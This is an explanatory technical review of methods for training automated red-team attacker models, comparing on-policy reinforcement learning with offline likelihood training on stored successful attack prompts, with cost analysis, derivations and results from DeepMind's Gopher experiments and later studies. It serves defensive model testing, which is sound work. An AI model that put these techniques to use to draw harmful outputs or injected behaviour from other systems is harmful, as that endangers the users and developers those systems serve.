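# Training red-team attackers on stored attack prompts compared with on-policy reinforcement learning

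## How an attacker model is trained and what each training step costs

Automated red-teaming uses one language model to search for prompts that make another misbehave. Misbehaviour here covers insults, help with crimes, leaks of private data and, in systems that browse the web or handle files, obeying instructions that an outsider has planted in the pages or files. Developers search for these faults before release so that they can repair the model, usually by training it further. As an example of faults found only after release, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company had to take down after users led it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

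A developer could instead leave the model as it is and filter its responses. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) object that filtering uses extra computing time on every query, because the model may have to generate several responses before one passes, and that sometimes none will pass. Human testers can find the faults beforehand, and companies still employ them, but they are slow and expensive. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), people produce good examples of successful attacks, but not enough of them, or enough variety, to train a robust model.

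Automated red-teaming has three roles. The *attacker* is the language model that writes the prompts. The *target* is the model under test, which some papers call the victim or the defender. The *judge* reads the target's response, usually together with the prompt, and scores how harmful the response is. A judge may be a classifier built for the purpose, a general language model with a written rubric, or a few lines of code that, for example, check the response for social security numbers. The attacker doesn't need access to the target's inner workings, only the ability to send it a prompt and get text back.

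Perez and colleagues described a basic scheme in which an attacker model generates prompts, a target model answers them, and a classifier scores the answers. The attacker can do this without learning. It starts to learn when the scores are fed back to it and change what it writes next, and most of the expense comes from this step.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The attacker starts as an ordinary pretrained language model, sometimes after a little practice on known attack prompts, and then goes through the same cycle thousands of times:

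1. The attacker generates a batch of prompts. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its own probabilities, so the prompts vary.
2. The target responds to each prompt. Its responses vary too, so some researchers draw several per prompt.
3. The judge scores every response. The average over a prompt's responses serves as that prompt's reward.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the attacker's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that prompts with high rewards become more probable.

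A *rollout* is one prompt and the target's response or responses to it. A *reward call* scores a prompt, which takes at least one target response and one run of the judge.

In the usual formulation the attacker maximises

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where R(y) is the judge's score for the target's response y, and E is the average over the attacker's prompts and the target's responses. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker π has drifted from the pretrained model π₀ it started from, and β sets the weight of that penalty. Without it, the attacker could settle on gibberish that happens to trip the target, which no ordinary user would type and which a simple filter would catch.

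A single reward is hard to interpret, so many current systems compare prompts with one another. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a loop in which the attacker writes several candidate prompts for each of a set of goals. Every candidate goes to the target and then to the scorer before the attacker receives a single update, which depends on how each candidate did against the others with the same goal. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that a group of candidates that all get the same score provides no learning signal, although it uses its full share of computation. A target that refuses nearly everything would presumably produce many such groups.

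### Where the cost arises

Gholipour and colleagues divide a training step into four timed phases: generation, scoring, the update, and copying the new parameters to the machines that generate text. Red-teaming splits generation in two, because a second model has to write as well:

T(step) = T(attacker writes) + T(target responds) + T(judge scores) + T(update) + T(copy)

The target takes part only in the second term and the judge only in the third. The other three concern the attacker alone. (The survey covers models that learn to reason, where the model under training writes all of the long text itself. Its measurements of how the time divides up therefore do not carry over to red-teaming.)

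Language models write text more slowly than they read it, because they generate one token at a time and each token requires another pass through the network. A judge that only has to grade a finished text can do so in a single pass. *Jet-RL* (2026) also distinguishes generation from scoring, and identifies generation as the bottleneck of reinforcement learning for language models generally.

*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, as the attacker, while several of the targets have 7 or 8 billion. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a 7-billion-parameter target needs about 56 times as much per token as the attacker. Lee and colleagues also draw five responses to each prompt. Updating a model as small as GPT-2 takes little computation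 by comparison, so most of the computation in a training step goes to running the target and the judge.

The judge can be larger than the target. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge with 8 billion parameters, larger than the attacker (1.5 billion) and every target the attacker is trained against. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the judge is GPT-4.1, a commercial model, which has to generate text to grade the target's response, the attacker's prompt and the attacker's written reasoning, each on several scales from 0 to 10.

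Not every attacker is small, though. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) pairs an 8-billion-parameter attacker with targets that range from a model of the same size to the much larger Mixtral-8x22B. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI system whose attacker is a strong reasoning model that can try many drafts on the target before it submits a final attack. OpenAI trained it with as much compute as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. The attacker's own reasoning uses a significant share of the compute in this system, and a single rollout can involve many calls to the target. Fresh rollouts take a lot of compute whether the attacker is small or large, but the target and the judge account for nearly all of it only when the attacker is small.

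### On-policy, off-policy and offline

How many fresh rollouts a method needs depends on which prompts it can learn from. Reinforcement learning has three terms for this, and two of them sound alike. ("Policy" is the field's word for the model under training, here the attacker.)

*On-policy* methods train the attacker only on samples from its current version. Each update changes the attacker, so the next update needs new prompts, responses and scores. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common choice for training attackers, is on-policy, and Yun and colleagues consider it a basic limitation that PPO cannot naturally reuse old samples.

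*Off-policy* methods can also learn from prompts that an older or altered version of the attacker wrote. They typically keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past prompts with their scores. Reusing a prompt from the buffer takes no target or judge time, because its score is already stored. But as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, off-policy methods often still collect new data while they learn.

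*Offline* methods do not. They work from a fixed set of samples, and training adds nothing to it.

The distinction between off-policy and offline training matters because GFlowNet fine-tuning, one of the main methods in this field, is off-policy but not offline. It is a form of reinforcement learning that aims to sample prompts in proportion to their reward, instead of seeking only the best one. In Lee and colleagues' version, a coin toss for each place in the batch decides whether the algorithm takes a stored prompt from the replay buffer or samples a new one from the attacker, sometimes with the attacker's randomness turned up or down. Their paper presents the method as off-policy and, in its limitations section, describes it as "trained online", and both descriptions are correct.

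With their settings, about 64 of the 128 prompts in a batch are new in an average step. The target model responds to each new prompt five times and the judge scores each response, so a step takes about 320 target responses and 320 judge runs. Over the 5,000 training steps, that comes to about 1.6 million of each. Without the replay buffer, the same batch size would need about twice as many.

Likelihood training on stored prompts, which raises the probability that the attacker gives to each of them, is offline and needs no calls at all while it runs. The comparison therefore has three sides:

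| Method | Prompts the attacker learns from | Target and judge calls during training |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy reinforcement learning | New ones from the current attacker | For every prompt |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning (off-policy) | New ones and a replay buffer | For the new prompts |
| Likelihood training (offline) | A fixed store | None |

The zero in the last row depends on having suitable stored data, because offline learning cannot explore. If the data contain no example of some rewarding behaviour, the learner may have no way to discover it. Levine and colleagues set this problem aside because the learning algorithm cannot solve it, and they assume that the data cover rewarding behaviour well enough. Red-teamers can't assume this as easily. Their stored prompts come from an earlier search, which also required calls to the target and the judge, and any kinds of attack that search missed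 are probably missing from the stored prompts too.

### Success rate, cosine distance and mode collapse

A cheap way to train attackers is worth having only if the attackers are good, and researchers mostly judge that by two numbers.

The *success rate* is the share of the attacker's prompts that draw a response the judge calls harmful. Lee and colleagues, who call it the toxicity rate, count a prompt as successful when the judge puts the probability of harm above 0.5. Success rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable, because they depend on the judge and on what is counted. Perez and colleagues warn that a poor classifier can flag harmless responses and, worse, miss whole types of failure. Lowering the threshold catches more real failures but also produces more false alarms. Hong and colleagues count every prompt the attacker wrote during training, while Lee and colleagues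 sample prompts from the finished attacker. In one of their tests, Wallace and colleagues count a scenario as broken if at least one of many attempts works.

*Cosine distance* measures variety. A separate model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, a vector, such that prompts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For two prompts with vectors a and b the distance is

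1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The average over all pairs of prompts is the attacker's score. Hong and colleagues and Perez and colleagues also use Self-BLEU, which compares wording instead of meaning and is lower for more varied prompts.

Success rate and cosine distance are each easy to raise at the expense of the other. An attacker that repeats one working prompt has a perfect success rate and a cosine distance of zero, while one that writes random sentences produces highly varied prompts that almost never succeed. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends towards the first outcome. Its objective rewards effective prompts but not new ones, so, as Hong and colleagues explain, once training finds a few prompts that work, it reinforces them and the attacker stops trying others. This narrowing to one or a few kinds of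 prompt is called *mode collapse*. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same tendency towards nearly identical attacks.

Developers use the successful prompts for *safety fine-tuning*, in which they train the target to refuse them. Collapse defeats this purpose because a target that has learned to refuse a thousand versions of one request may be no safer against a different one.

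Cosine distance is an imperfect measure of how diverse an attacker's prompts are. Yun and colleagues observe that prompts can score well on it and still cluster in a few categories of harm, such as privacy, so they also compare the categories the judge assigns to them. Beutel and colleagues concede that diversity is hard even to define. A high cosine distance suggests that the attacker has not collapsed completely, but it does not prove that the attacker covers the target's weaknesses.

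### Why developers repeat the tests

The cost of a training run matters more when a developer has to red-team repeatedly, which may be necessary because each result applies to a particular version of a model, and versions change. In its account of how it plans red-teaming campaigns, OpenAI notes that the version testers receive affects what they find. Testing an early version without safeguards, it says, helps show the risks of the model's new abilities but may miss gaps in the safeguards.

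Another reason is that the known attacks' old scores are out of date once safety fine-tuning has taught the target to refuse them, and the developer still has to find out which other attacks succeed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that the company continually trains updated models for its browser agent against its best automated attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed. Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI has used a series of increasingly strong attackers in training each production model since GPT-5.2.

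A company may also need to test several models at once, of different sizes or from different suppliers. On-policy training requires another full run of fresh prompts, responses and scores for each new, updated or repaired model that needs its own attacker.

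## Why likelihood training needs no new samples or scores

Reinforcement learning and likelihood training both make certain prompts more probable. They differ in where those prompts come from and how much weight each one gets, and these differences determine whether training has to keep calling the target and the judge.

In the formulas below, p(x) is the probability that the current attacker writes the prompt x, and p_ref(x) is the same probability for the pretrained model the attacker started from. r(x) is the judge's average score for x, and λ is the penalty weight, written as β in the earlier formula.

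### The policy gradient

In this notation, the objective that reinforcement learning maximises is

J = E_p[r(x)] − λ · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where E_p is the average over prompts that the current attacker writes. To increase J, the algorithm needs its gradient ∇J, which gives the effect on J of a small change in each of the attacker's parameters. It can't compute derivatives through a target that only sends back text, but it doesn't have to, because r(x) does not depend on the attacker's parameters. Only p(x) does, and ∇p(x) = p(x) · ∇log p(x). This gives the *policy gradient*:

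∇J = E_p[ (r(x) − λ log(p(x)/p_ref(x))) · ∇log p(x) ]

The last factor, ∇log p(x), is the change in the parameters that makes x more probable, and the bracket in front of it sets the step size. Most algorithms also subtract a baseline from r(x), such as the average score in the batch. Prompts that score below average then get a negative weight and become less probable. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average.

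The algorithm can't average over every possible prompt, so it estimates the gradient from a batch, which has to be sampled from p. Each update changes p, so the old batch contains too many of the prompts that the attacker now produces less often and too few of those it now produces more often. The scores in the batch are still correct as long as the target and the judge stay the same.

### Why old samples are hard to reuse

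Proportions can be corrected. If an earlier version of the attacker, μ, wrote the prompts, then for any quantity f(x)

E_p[f(x)] = E_μ[ (p(x)/μ(x)) · f(x) ]

The ratio p(x)/μ(x) is the *importance weight*. A prompt that is twice as probable under p as under μ counts double. The correction is exact on average, provided that μ could have produced every prompt that p can produce.

In practice the weights are very noisy. A prompt's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes in each token compound in the weight. If each of 50 tokens has become 10% more probable, the weight is 1.1 to the power of 50, or about 117. If each has become 10% less probable, it is about 0.005. A single prompt can therefore outweigh the rest of its batch. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *VESPO* that the variance of the weight grows exponentially with text length. *Stabilizing Reinforcement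 Learning with LLMs* (2025) says the exact gradient for whole sequences is usually intractable for this reason.

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) lists remedies that cap the weight of each token, cap an average over the whole text, or leave out tokens with extreme weights. These methods reduce noise but introduce some bias. PPO also uses a cap. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that PPO's gradient can vanish once a sample's ratio leaves a narrow range around 1, so training may stall after more than a handful of updates on the same samples. Shen and colleagues replaced the hard cap with a smooth one and kept training stable through 64 successive updates from one large batch on mathematics and programming tasks, but their method still needs another batch afterwards.

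Le Roux and colleagues consider what happens when the algorithm ignores the weights and a success scores +1 and a failure −1. Training on old samples then raises the log-probability of the successes and lowers that of the failures. Because −log p(x) grows without bound as p(x) approaches zero, training can keep lowering the probability of the same failures until it ruins the model. On-policy training avoids this because a prompt that has become improbable rarely appears in the next batch. When Le Roux and colleagues reused samples in this way to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell substantially.

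Leaving out the failures removes the part without a limit. If every success then counts equally, the result is likelihood training.

### The likelihood gradient

For a store of N successful prompts x₁ to x_N, likelihood training maximises

L = (1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ)

and its gradient is

∇L = (1/N) · Σ ∇log p(xᵢ)

The gradient of L contains the same factor ∇log p as the policy gradient, but averages it over a fixed list of prompts. The list cannot become stale as the attacker changes, because L is defined as an average over that list. The gradient also contains no importance weights and no score r(x). The score is used only once, during the search, to decide which prompts to keep.

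The second stage of Lee and colleagues' method applies these formulas directly. It restarts from the original pretrained attacker, then repeatedly draws a small batch from the store, averages −log p(x) over it, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that average. This training doesn't use the target or the judge. The attacker doesn't generate text either, because a single pass through the network gives the probabilities of all the tokens in the stored prompts. Of the five parts of a reinforcement learning step, only the update remains.

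Likelihood training computes the exact gradient of a different objective, not an approximation of the policy gradient. Skipping new samples and scores is worthwhile only if training on that objective also produces a good attacker.

### What each method converges to

The penalised objective J has a known optimum, which appears when its terms are rearranged:

J = λ log Z − λ · KL(p ‖ p\*), where p\*(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

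Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so J is highest when p = p\*. The best attacker under this objective is the pretrained model with its probabilities shifted towards high-scoring prompts, and a smaller λ shifts them more. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets p_ref as a prior that the reward updates.

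For likelihood training, let q(x) be the share of the store that consists of prompt x, and H(q) = −Σ q(x) log q(x) its entropy, a measure of how spread out the store is. Then

L = −KL(q ‖ p) − H(q)

which is highest when p = q. The attacker learns to copy the store, including its proportions.

In a toy case with four possible prompts, the pretrained attacker writes A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Their scores are 0.1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and λ is 0.1, so the factors exp(r/λ) are about 2.7, 2,981, 8,103 and 13,360. Multiplying these by the pretrained probabilities gives about 1.1, 894, 1,621 and 1,336. Dividing each product by their sum, about 3,852, gives the penalised optimum.

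For likelihood training, suppose an earlier search stored 80 copies of B, 15 of C and 5 of D, and filtered out A.

| Attacker | A | B | C | D | Average score | Chance that two prompts are identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
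| Likelihood training, store as collected | 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood training, duplicates removed | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

Without the penalty, all the probability goes to D, although C scores nearly as well. Korbak and colleagues stress that this mode collapse would happen even with perfect exploration, because the objective is highest when the model writes only the best-scoring text. The penalty prevents it only if it is large enough. At λ = 0.01, D would still get about 99% of the probability.

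Likelihood training on the store as collected gives an attacker that mostly writes B, the weakest of the three prompts that passed. The search may have stored B often because B was easy to find or because the search had begun to collapse. L contains no scores that could offset B's frequency. Removing the duplicates makes the three prompts equally likely. The attacker's average score is then close to that of the penalised optimum, and its prompts are slightly more varied.

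The match is that close only because B, C and D have similar scores. In a store with many prompts that barely passed the filter, equal weights would lower the average. Removing exact copies would also do nothing if the search had stored 80 slight rewordings of B. To thin those out, a developer needs a similarity measure, such as cosine distance, and a cut-off.

Offline training can in principle reach the penalised optimum too. If we sample 100 prompts from the pretrained attacker (on average 40 A, 30 B, 20 C and 10 D), keep all of them, and multiply each prompt's term in L by exp(r(x)/λ), the optimum is exactly p\*. This requires the scores and a known source for the prompts. A search that updates the attacker as it runs stores prompts from thousands of versions of the attacker, so the right weights are unknown unless the search also recorded each prompt's probability under the version that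 wrote it.

### A lower bound on the success rate

Likelihood training has a firmer connection to success than the toy case suggests. Suppose that each prompt either works or doesn't, and let P be the probability that the attacker writes one that works. For any distribution q that contains only working prompts,

log P ≥ log E_q[p(x)/q(x)] ≥ E_q[log(p(x)/q(x))] = E_q[log p(x)] + H(q)

The first step holds because q may leave out some working prompts, which can only make the sum smaller. The second follows from Jensen's inequality, since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. On the right, E_q[log p(x)] is the likelihood objective L, and H(q) is constant because the store is fixed. So whenever likelihood training raises L, it raises a guaranteed minimum for the success rate without calling the target.

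The gap between log P and the bound is KL(q ‖ p_S), where p_S is the distribution of the attacker's own successful prompts. The bound is tight when the store has the same proportions as those successes. In the toy case, if B, C and D work and A does not, the pretrained attacker succeeds with probability 0.60. Its successes are B, C and D in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, so a store with that ratio would give a bound of exactly 0.60. The store with 80, 15 and 5 copies gives 0.49. An attacker that writes only D always succeeds, but the same store gives it a bound of zero because it never writes B or C.

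Fresh successes also give the right gradient, at least for the first update. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the gradient of log P, where P is the success rate, is the average of ∇log p(x) over the current model's own successes. Since ∇log P = ∇P/P, it points in the same direction as the gradient of the success rate. (When the attacker has several goals, the factor 1/P gives more weight to those on which success is rare, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.) So if a developer samples from the attacker, keeps the prompts that work and starts likelihood training on them, the first step is a policy-gradient step, apart from sampling noise. This doesn't carry over to later steps, because the stored prompts were sampled from the attacker before it was updated.

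An attacker that fitted the store perfectly would again close the gap between the bound and the true success rate, since it would write only working prompts in the stored proportions. Language models don't fit the store perfectly, and they also write similar prompts that aren't in it. Some of these fail and others succeed. Sampling and filtering again, then training on the new successes, closes the gap. This is why collection and likelihood training are repeated, and each round needs new responses and scores.

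Qin and Springenberg (2025) give a related bound in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* and show that it loosens as the model moves away from the source of its data. They illustrate the problem with two levers, one that wins half the time and one that always wins. If someone pulls them equally often and keeps only the successful pulls, the record contains twice as many pulls of the good lever as of the bad one. A model that copies this record chooses the good lever two-thirds of the time and wins 5/6 of its pulls, although it could win them all by always choosing the good lever. Attack prompts are like the levers when the target's responses vary between attempts, since some prompts work every time and some only half the time. Each further round of sampling and filtering doubles the ratio of good-lever pulls to bad-lever pulls, so the share of wins would rise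 from 0.83 to 0.90 and then to 0.94.

Reweighting the same data can also improve the model without new rounds. Qin and Springenberg multiply each stored success by an importance weight that is updated as the model changes, and in the lever example the model then chooses the good lever every time. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way on 1,000 worked solutions solved 66.7% of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, against 56.7% with ordinary likelihood training on the same data. That is a difference of three problems out of 30, and on the larger MATH500 test the two methods scored nearly the same, at 94.8% and 94.4%. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* proves that another reweighting gives a tighter bound than the ordinary method, but finds that it is unstable on some tasks.

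Qin and Springenberg note that their weighted version collapses to a single action, which happens to be the right one in their example. In an attacker, that would be mode collapse. Ordinary likelihood training keeps some probability on the weaker action. This is a fault when only the average reward counts, but it may be useful to a red-teamer, because a prompt that works half the time still reveals a weakness the developer has to fix.

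### Whether fresh samples add information

The bound does not settle whether on-policy training is worth the extra sampling and scoring. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studied this question for models that learn from pairs of texts in which people preferred one text to the other. Developers can train the model directly on the pairs, which is the offline method, or they can first fit a reward model to the pairs and then use it to score fresh samples from the model being trained.

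In theory, training a reward model on preference pairs and then using it to score new samples gains nothing over likelihood training on the same pairs. Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods end with the same model if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the language model can express the same functions. The intuition is that the reward model learns only from the pairs, so its scores for new samples can't add information about what people prefer.

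In practice, generating fresh samples and scoring them with a reward model helped. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports how often GPT-4o preferred a model's summaries of online posts to summaries written by people. A 1.4-billion-parameter model won 49.7% of the comparisons after offline training and 52.2% after a second pass over the same pairs. With fresh samples it won 56.1%, although the loss function, starting model and number of updates were the same as in the first offline run. The paper's preferred explanation is that recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can therefore learn the task from fewer examples, and the search for a good summariser only has to consider models that are optimal for some simple reward. The paper tests this explanation on tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. The gain from fresh samples shrank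 to about one point for two-word summaries, and it disappeared when the score was word overlap with a hidden reference summary.

The case for offline training is weaker in red-teaming than this theory implies. The proof assumes a reward model fitted to the stored data, whereas an attacker's reward comes from running the target. Each new rollout therefore provides evidence about the target's behaviour that the stored data may not contain. The proof would be more relevant if a developer trained a predictor of success on stored prompts and then trained the attacker against that predictor instead of the target.

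The summarisation results don't apply directly to red-team attackers either. The offline method in those experiments learned from both preferred and rejected texts, while likelihood training learns only from successful prompts. The results were also reported as win rates, which don't measure variety.

### What an attacker can lose

The first possible loss is exploration. Suppose the search missed a fifth prompt, E, that works every time. Likelihood training could make E more probable only through its resemblance to stored prompts. The trained attacker does write prompts that are not in the store, but they aren't tested during training. On-policy training may also miss E, because the attacker has to write it first and a collapsed attacker may never do so. But if the attacker does write E, training on its score immediately makes it more probable.

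Likelihood training also gets no signal from failures. Raising the probability of the stored prompts lowers the total for all other prompts, because probabilities add up to 1, but it doesn't target the ones that failed during the search. This matters most for near misses. If a prompt works and a slight rewording of it fails, likelihood training on the first will probably make both more likely, whereas reinforcement learning would score the rewording and make it less likely. Le Roux and colleagues add that a model trained only on successes tends to stay close to the source of its data, which limits its progress until someone collects new samples.

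This loss comes from discarding the failures, not from working offline. In the method that Le Roux and colleagues propose, successes get full weight, as in likelihood training, while each failure gets an importance weight capped at 1. As a failed sample becomes less probable, its weight shrinks towards zero, so its effect on training fades before it can damage the model. The method can run on a fixed data set, and red-teamers would not need to score the failures again, because the search has already scored them.

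Finally, the attacker inherits the biases of the collection, including the 80 copies of B and the effects of lucky scores. Suppose a prompt draws a harmful response one time in five and the search judges it on a single response. It then has a 20% chance of entering the store, where it counts as much as a prompt that works every time. On-policy training would score it again whenever the attacker wrote it, and its average score would soon drop. A developer can get some of the same protection by using one more reward call to rescore each stored prompt before training.

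## Early supervised attackers: DeepMind's comparison of 2022 and Meta's repeated rounds of 2023

Two early experiments, published by DeepMind in 2022 and Meta in 2023, trained attackers to maximize the likelihood of prompts that had already worked. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the success rates don't indicate how easily anyone could attack a current model. The experiments are still relevant to the choice of training method. DeepMind trained once on a fixed store of prompts and then added reinforcement learning, while Meta collected a new store in every round.

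### DeepMind's store of 18,444 questions

Perez and colleagues attacked Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a chatbot made by putting a handwritten introduction before each conversation with DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, Gopher. The attacker was also a 280-billion-parameter Gopher model. For the judge, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher to recognise offensive remarks in dialogue. Its accuracy on human-labelled conversations was 84.5%.

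The search that filled the store involved no training. Given a one-line instruction, the attacker generated 500,000 different questions that could open a conversation. The target answered them, and the judge classified 3.7% of the answers as offensive, which left 18,444 successful questions. Each success therefore took an average of about 27 target responses and 27 judge runs.

Perez and colleagues used these results in three ways. The simplest was *few-shot* prompting, which leaves the attacker's parameters unchanged. They put five of the attacker's earlier questions into its instructions as examples and let it continue the list. They chose the examples at random but made high-scoring questions much more likely to be picked.

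The second was likelihood training. They trained the attacker on 90% of the successes, about 16,600 questions, and kept the rest to check for overfitting. To preserve variety, they went through the data only once, which took about 260 updates with batches of 64.

The third was reinforcement learning with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an on-policy method. This attacker started from the one that likelihood training had produced, not from plain Gopher, and the KL penalty measured how far it drifted from that starting point. The experiment therefore compares likelihood training alone with likelihood training followed by reinforcement learning.

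The loss combined the two aims as α · KL + (1 − α) · A2C, and Perez and colleagues tried α = 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. They evaluated 2,598 questions from each method, to match the number of conversation openers in an existing set that paid human testers had written:

| Source of the questions | Success rate | Self-BLEU (lower = more varied) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, instruction only | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
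| Few-shot prompting | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Likelihood training | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Human testers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Supervised likelihood training more than doubled the success rate, but few-shot prompting did nearly as well without any training and produced more varied questions. Human testers had a higher success rate than the supervised attacker and also asked more varied questions.

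Part of the reason must be that they trained the attacker so lightly. About 260 updates at a low learning rate moved it only slightly towards the stored questions. Every stored question had worked at least once, so an attacker that copied them would presumably have succeeded far more often than 8.7% of the time, even if some had worked only by chance on a single response. But it would have been useless, since the developer already had those questions. The result covers only one cautious setting of likelihood training, and a longer run might have increased success and reduced variety, much as reinforcement learning did.

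### Success against variety

With the strongest penalty, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 8.7% to 13.9% and lowered the share of distinct three-word sequences by only about one percentage point. Weakening the penalty to α = 0.35 doubled that rate, but the share of distinct sequences fell by almost half.

At α = 0.3, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 42.3% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the same word. In a sample of 2,598 questions, it would succeed about 1,100 times, compared with about 226 for the supervised attacker. A developer who wanted many examples of one weakness would choose the reinforcement-learning attacker, but might learn more about how many weaknesses the target had from the supervised attacker's successes.

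It may seem odd that moving α from 0.4 to 0.3 should matter so much. Dividing the loss by 1 − α turns it into the penalised objective of the previous section, with λ = α/(1 − α), or about 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43 for the three settings. The reward was −log(1 − s), where s is the judge's probability that the response is offensive. In the formula for the penalised optimum, each question's original probability is then multiplied by

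exp(−log(1 − s)/λ) = (1 − s)^(−1/λ)

A question that always scores 0.99 and one that always scores 0.5 both count as successes, but the optimum favours the first by a factor of 50^(1/λ), which is about 350 at α = 0.4, 1,400 at α = 0.35 and 9,200 at α = 0.3. These figures are only a rough guide, because real training stops short of the optimum and the calculation assumes that the penalty is the full KL divergence between whole questions. They do show that small changes in α have a large effect, because the penalty acts through an exponent. The reward also has no upper limit as s approaches 1, so it keeps pushing the attacker towards questions the judge classifies with the most confidence, even when their scores are already well above the threshold for success.

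A stronger penalty can only partly address the loss of variety. Hong and colleagues point out that it makes the attacker imitate its reference model, which reduces success if the reference is poor at red-teaming. In DeepMind's experiment the reference was the supervised attacker, so the penalty could at most preserve the variety that remained after likelihood training.

Offensive questions tend to draw offensive answers, which explains some of the reinforcement-trained attackers' gain. The judge called 9.0% of the supervised attacker's questions offensive, compared with 18.9% for the reinforcement-trained attacker at α = 0.3. But 42.3% of the answers to the α = 0.3 attacker were offensive, so at least 23% of its questions were inoffensive but still drew an offensive answer. The human testers asked offensive questions much more often, 35.6% of the time.

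The strongest alternative to mild reinforcement learning was few-shot prompting, which takes much less compute because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Perez and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Gopher as the attacker and prompted it with examples from the 500,000 questions it had already generated. When they favoured high-scoring examples most heavily, the attacker's success rate was 13.4%, about the same as reinforcement learning at α = 0.4. Its questions were also more varied, with a Self-BLEU of 33.7 compared with 51.8, though some of that difference comes from the smaller model, which wrote more varied questions to begin with. Of the attacker's questions, 36.1% were themselves offensive.

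Newer attackers still lose variety. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker three times, rewarding it only for success. By the final check, the share of test goals on which its first attempt worked had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%, while the average cosine distance between attacks on the same goal had fallen by 37–39%. In two of the three runs, variety first rose for a few updates, to as much as 1.66 times its starting value, so an attacker that produces varied attacks early in training can still narrow later. Tava chose when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the exact size of the loss less certain. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports a similar collapse in variety, which two recent countermeasures failed to prevent.

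### The same experiment with two different stores

Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023), in *No Offense Taken*, repeated DeepMind's experiment with small public models. The attacker was GPT-2 Large, with about 770 million parameters, and the target was the chatbot BlenderBot. Unlike DeepMind, they ran the supervised and reinforcement learning stages twice, once from a store of successful attacks found by plain sampling and once from a store found by few-shot prompting.

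| Store | Likelihood training: success rate | Self-BLEU | Then reinforcement learning: success rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 3.7% | 45.0 | 4.2% | 38.8 |
| Few-shot prompting | 42.1% | 51.0 | 68.9% | 59.5 |

Changing the stored prompts made far more difference than adding reinforcement learning. With the weaker set of prompts, reinforcement learning on fresh samples and scores raised the success rate by less than half a percentage point. Likelihood training alone on the stronger set reached ten times the success rate of reinforcement learning with the weaker set. These four attackers ranked in the same order against two other chatbots.

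The better store was strongly biased towards sexual content. Training amplified the bias, and 83% of the lines from the best reinforcement-trained attacker contained one particular word. Srivastava and colleagues warn that such an attacker is no use for finding other failures, such as racial prejudice. The 68.9% success rate therefore partly measures how well the attacker exploited a single subject. Training on the store from plain sampling may have given a low success rate because only 1.67% of sampling attempts succeeded, which would leave a small store unless the search was very large.

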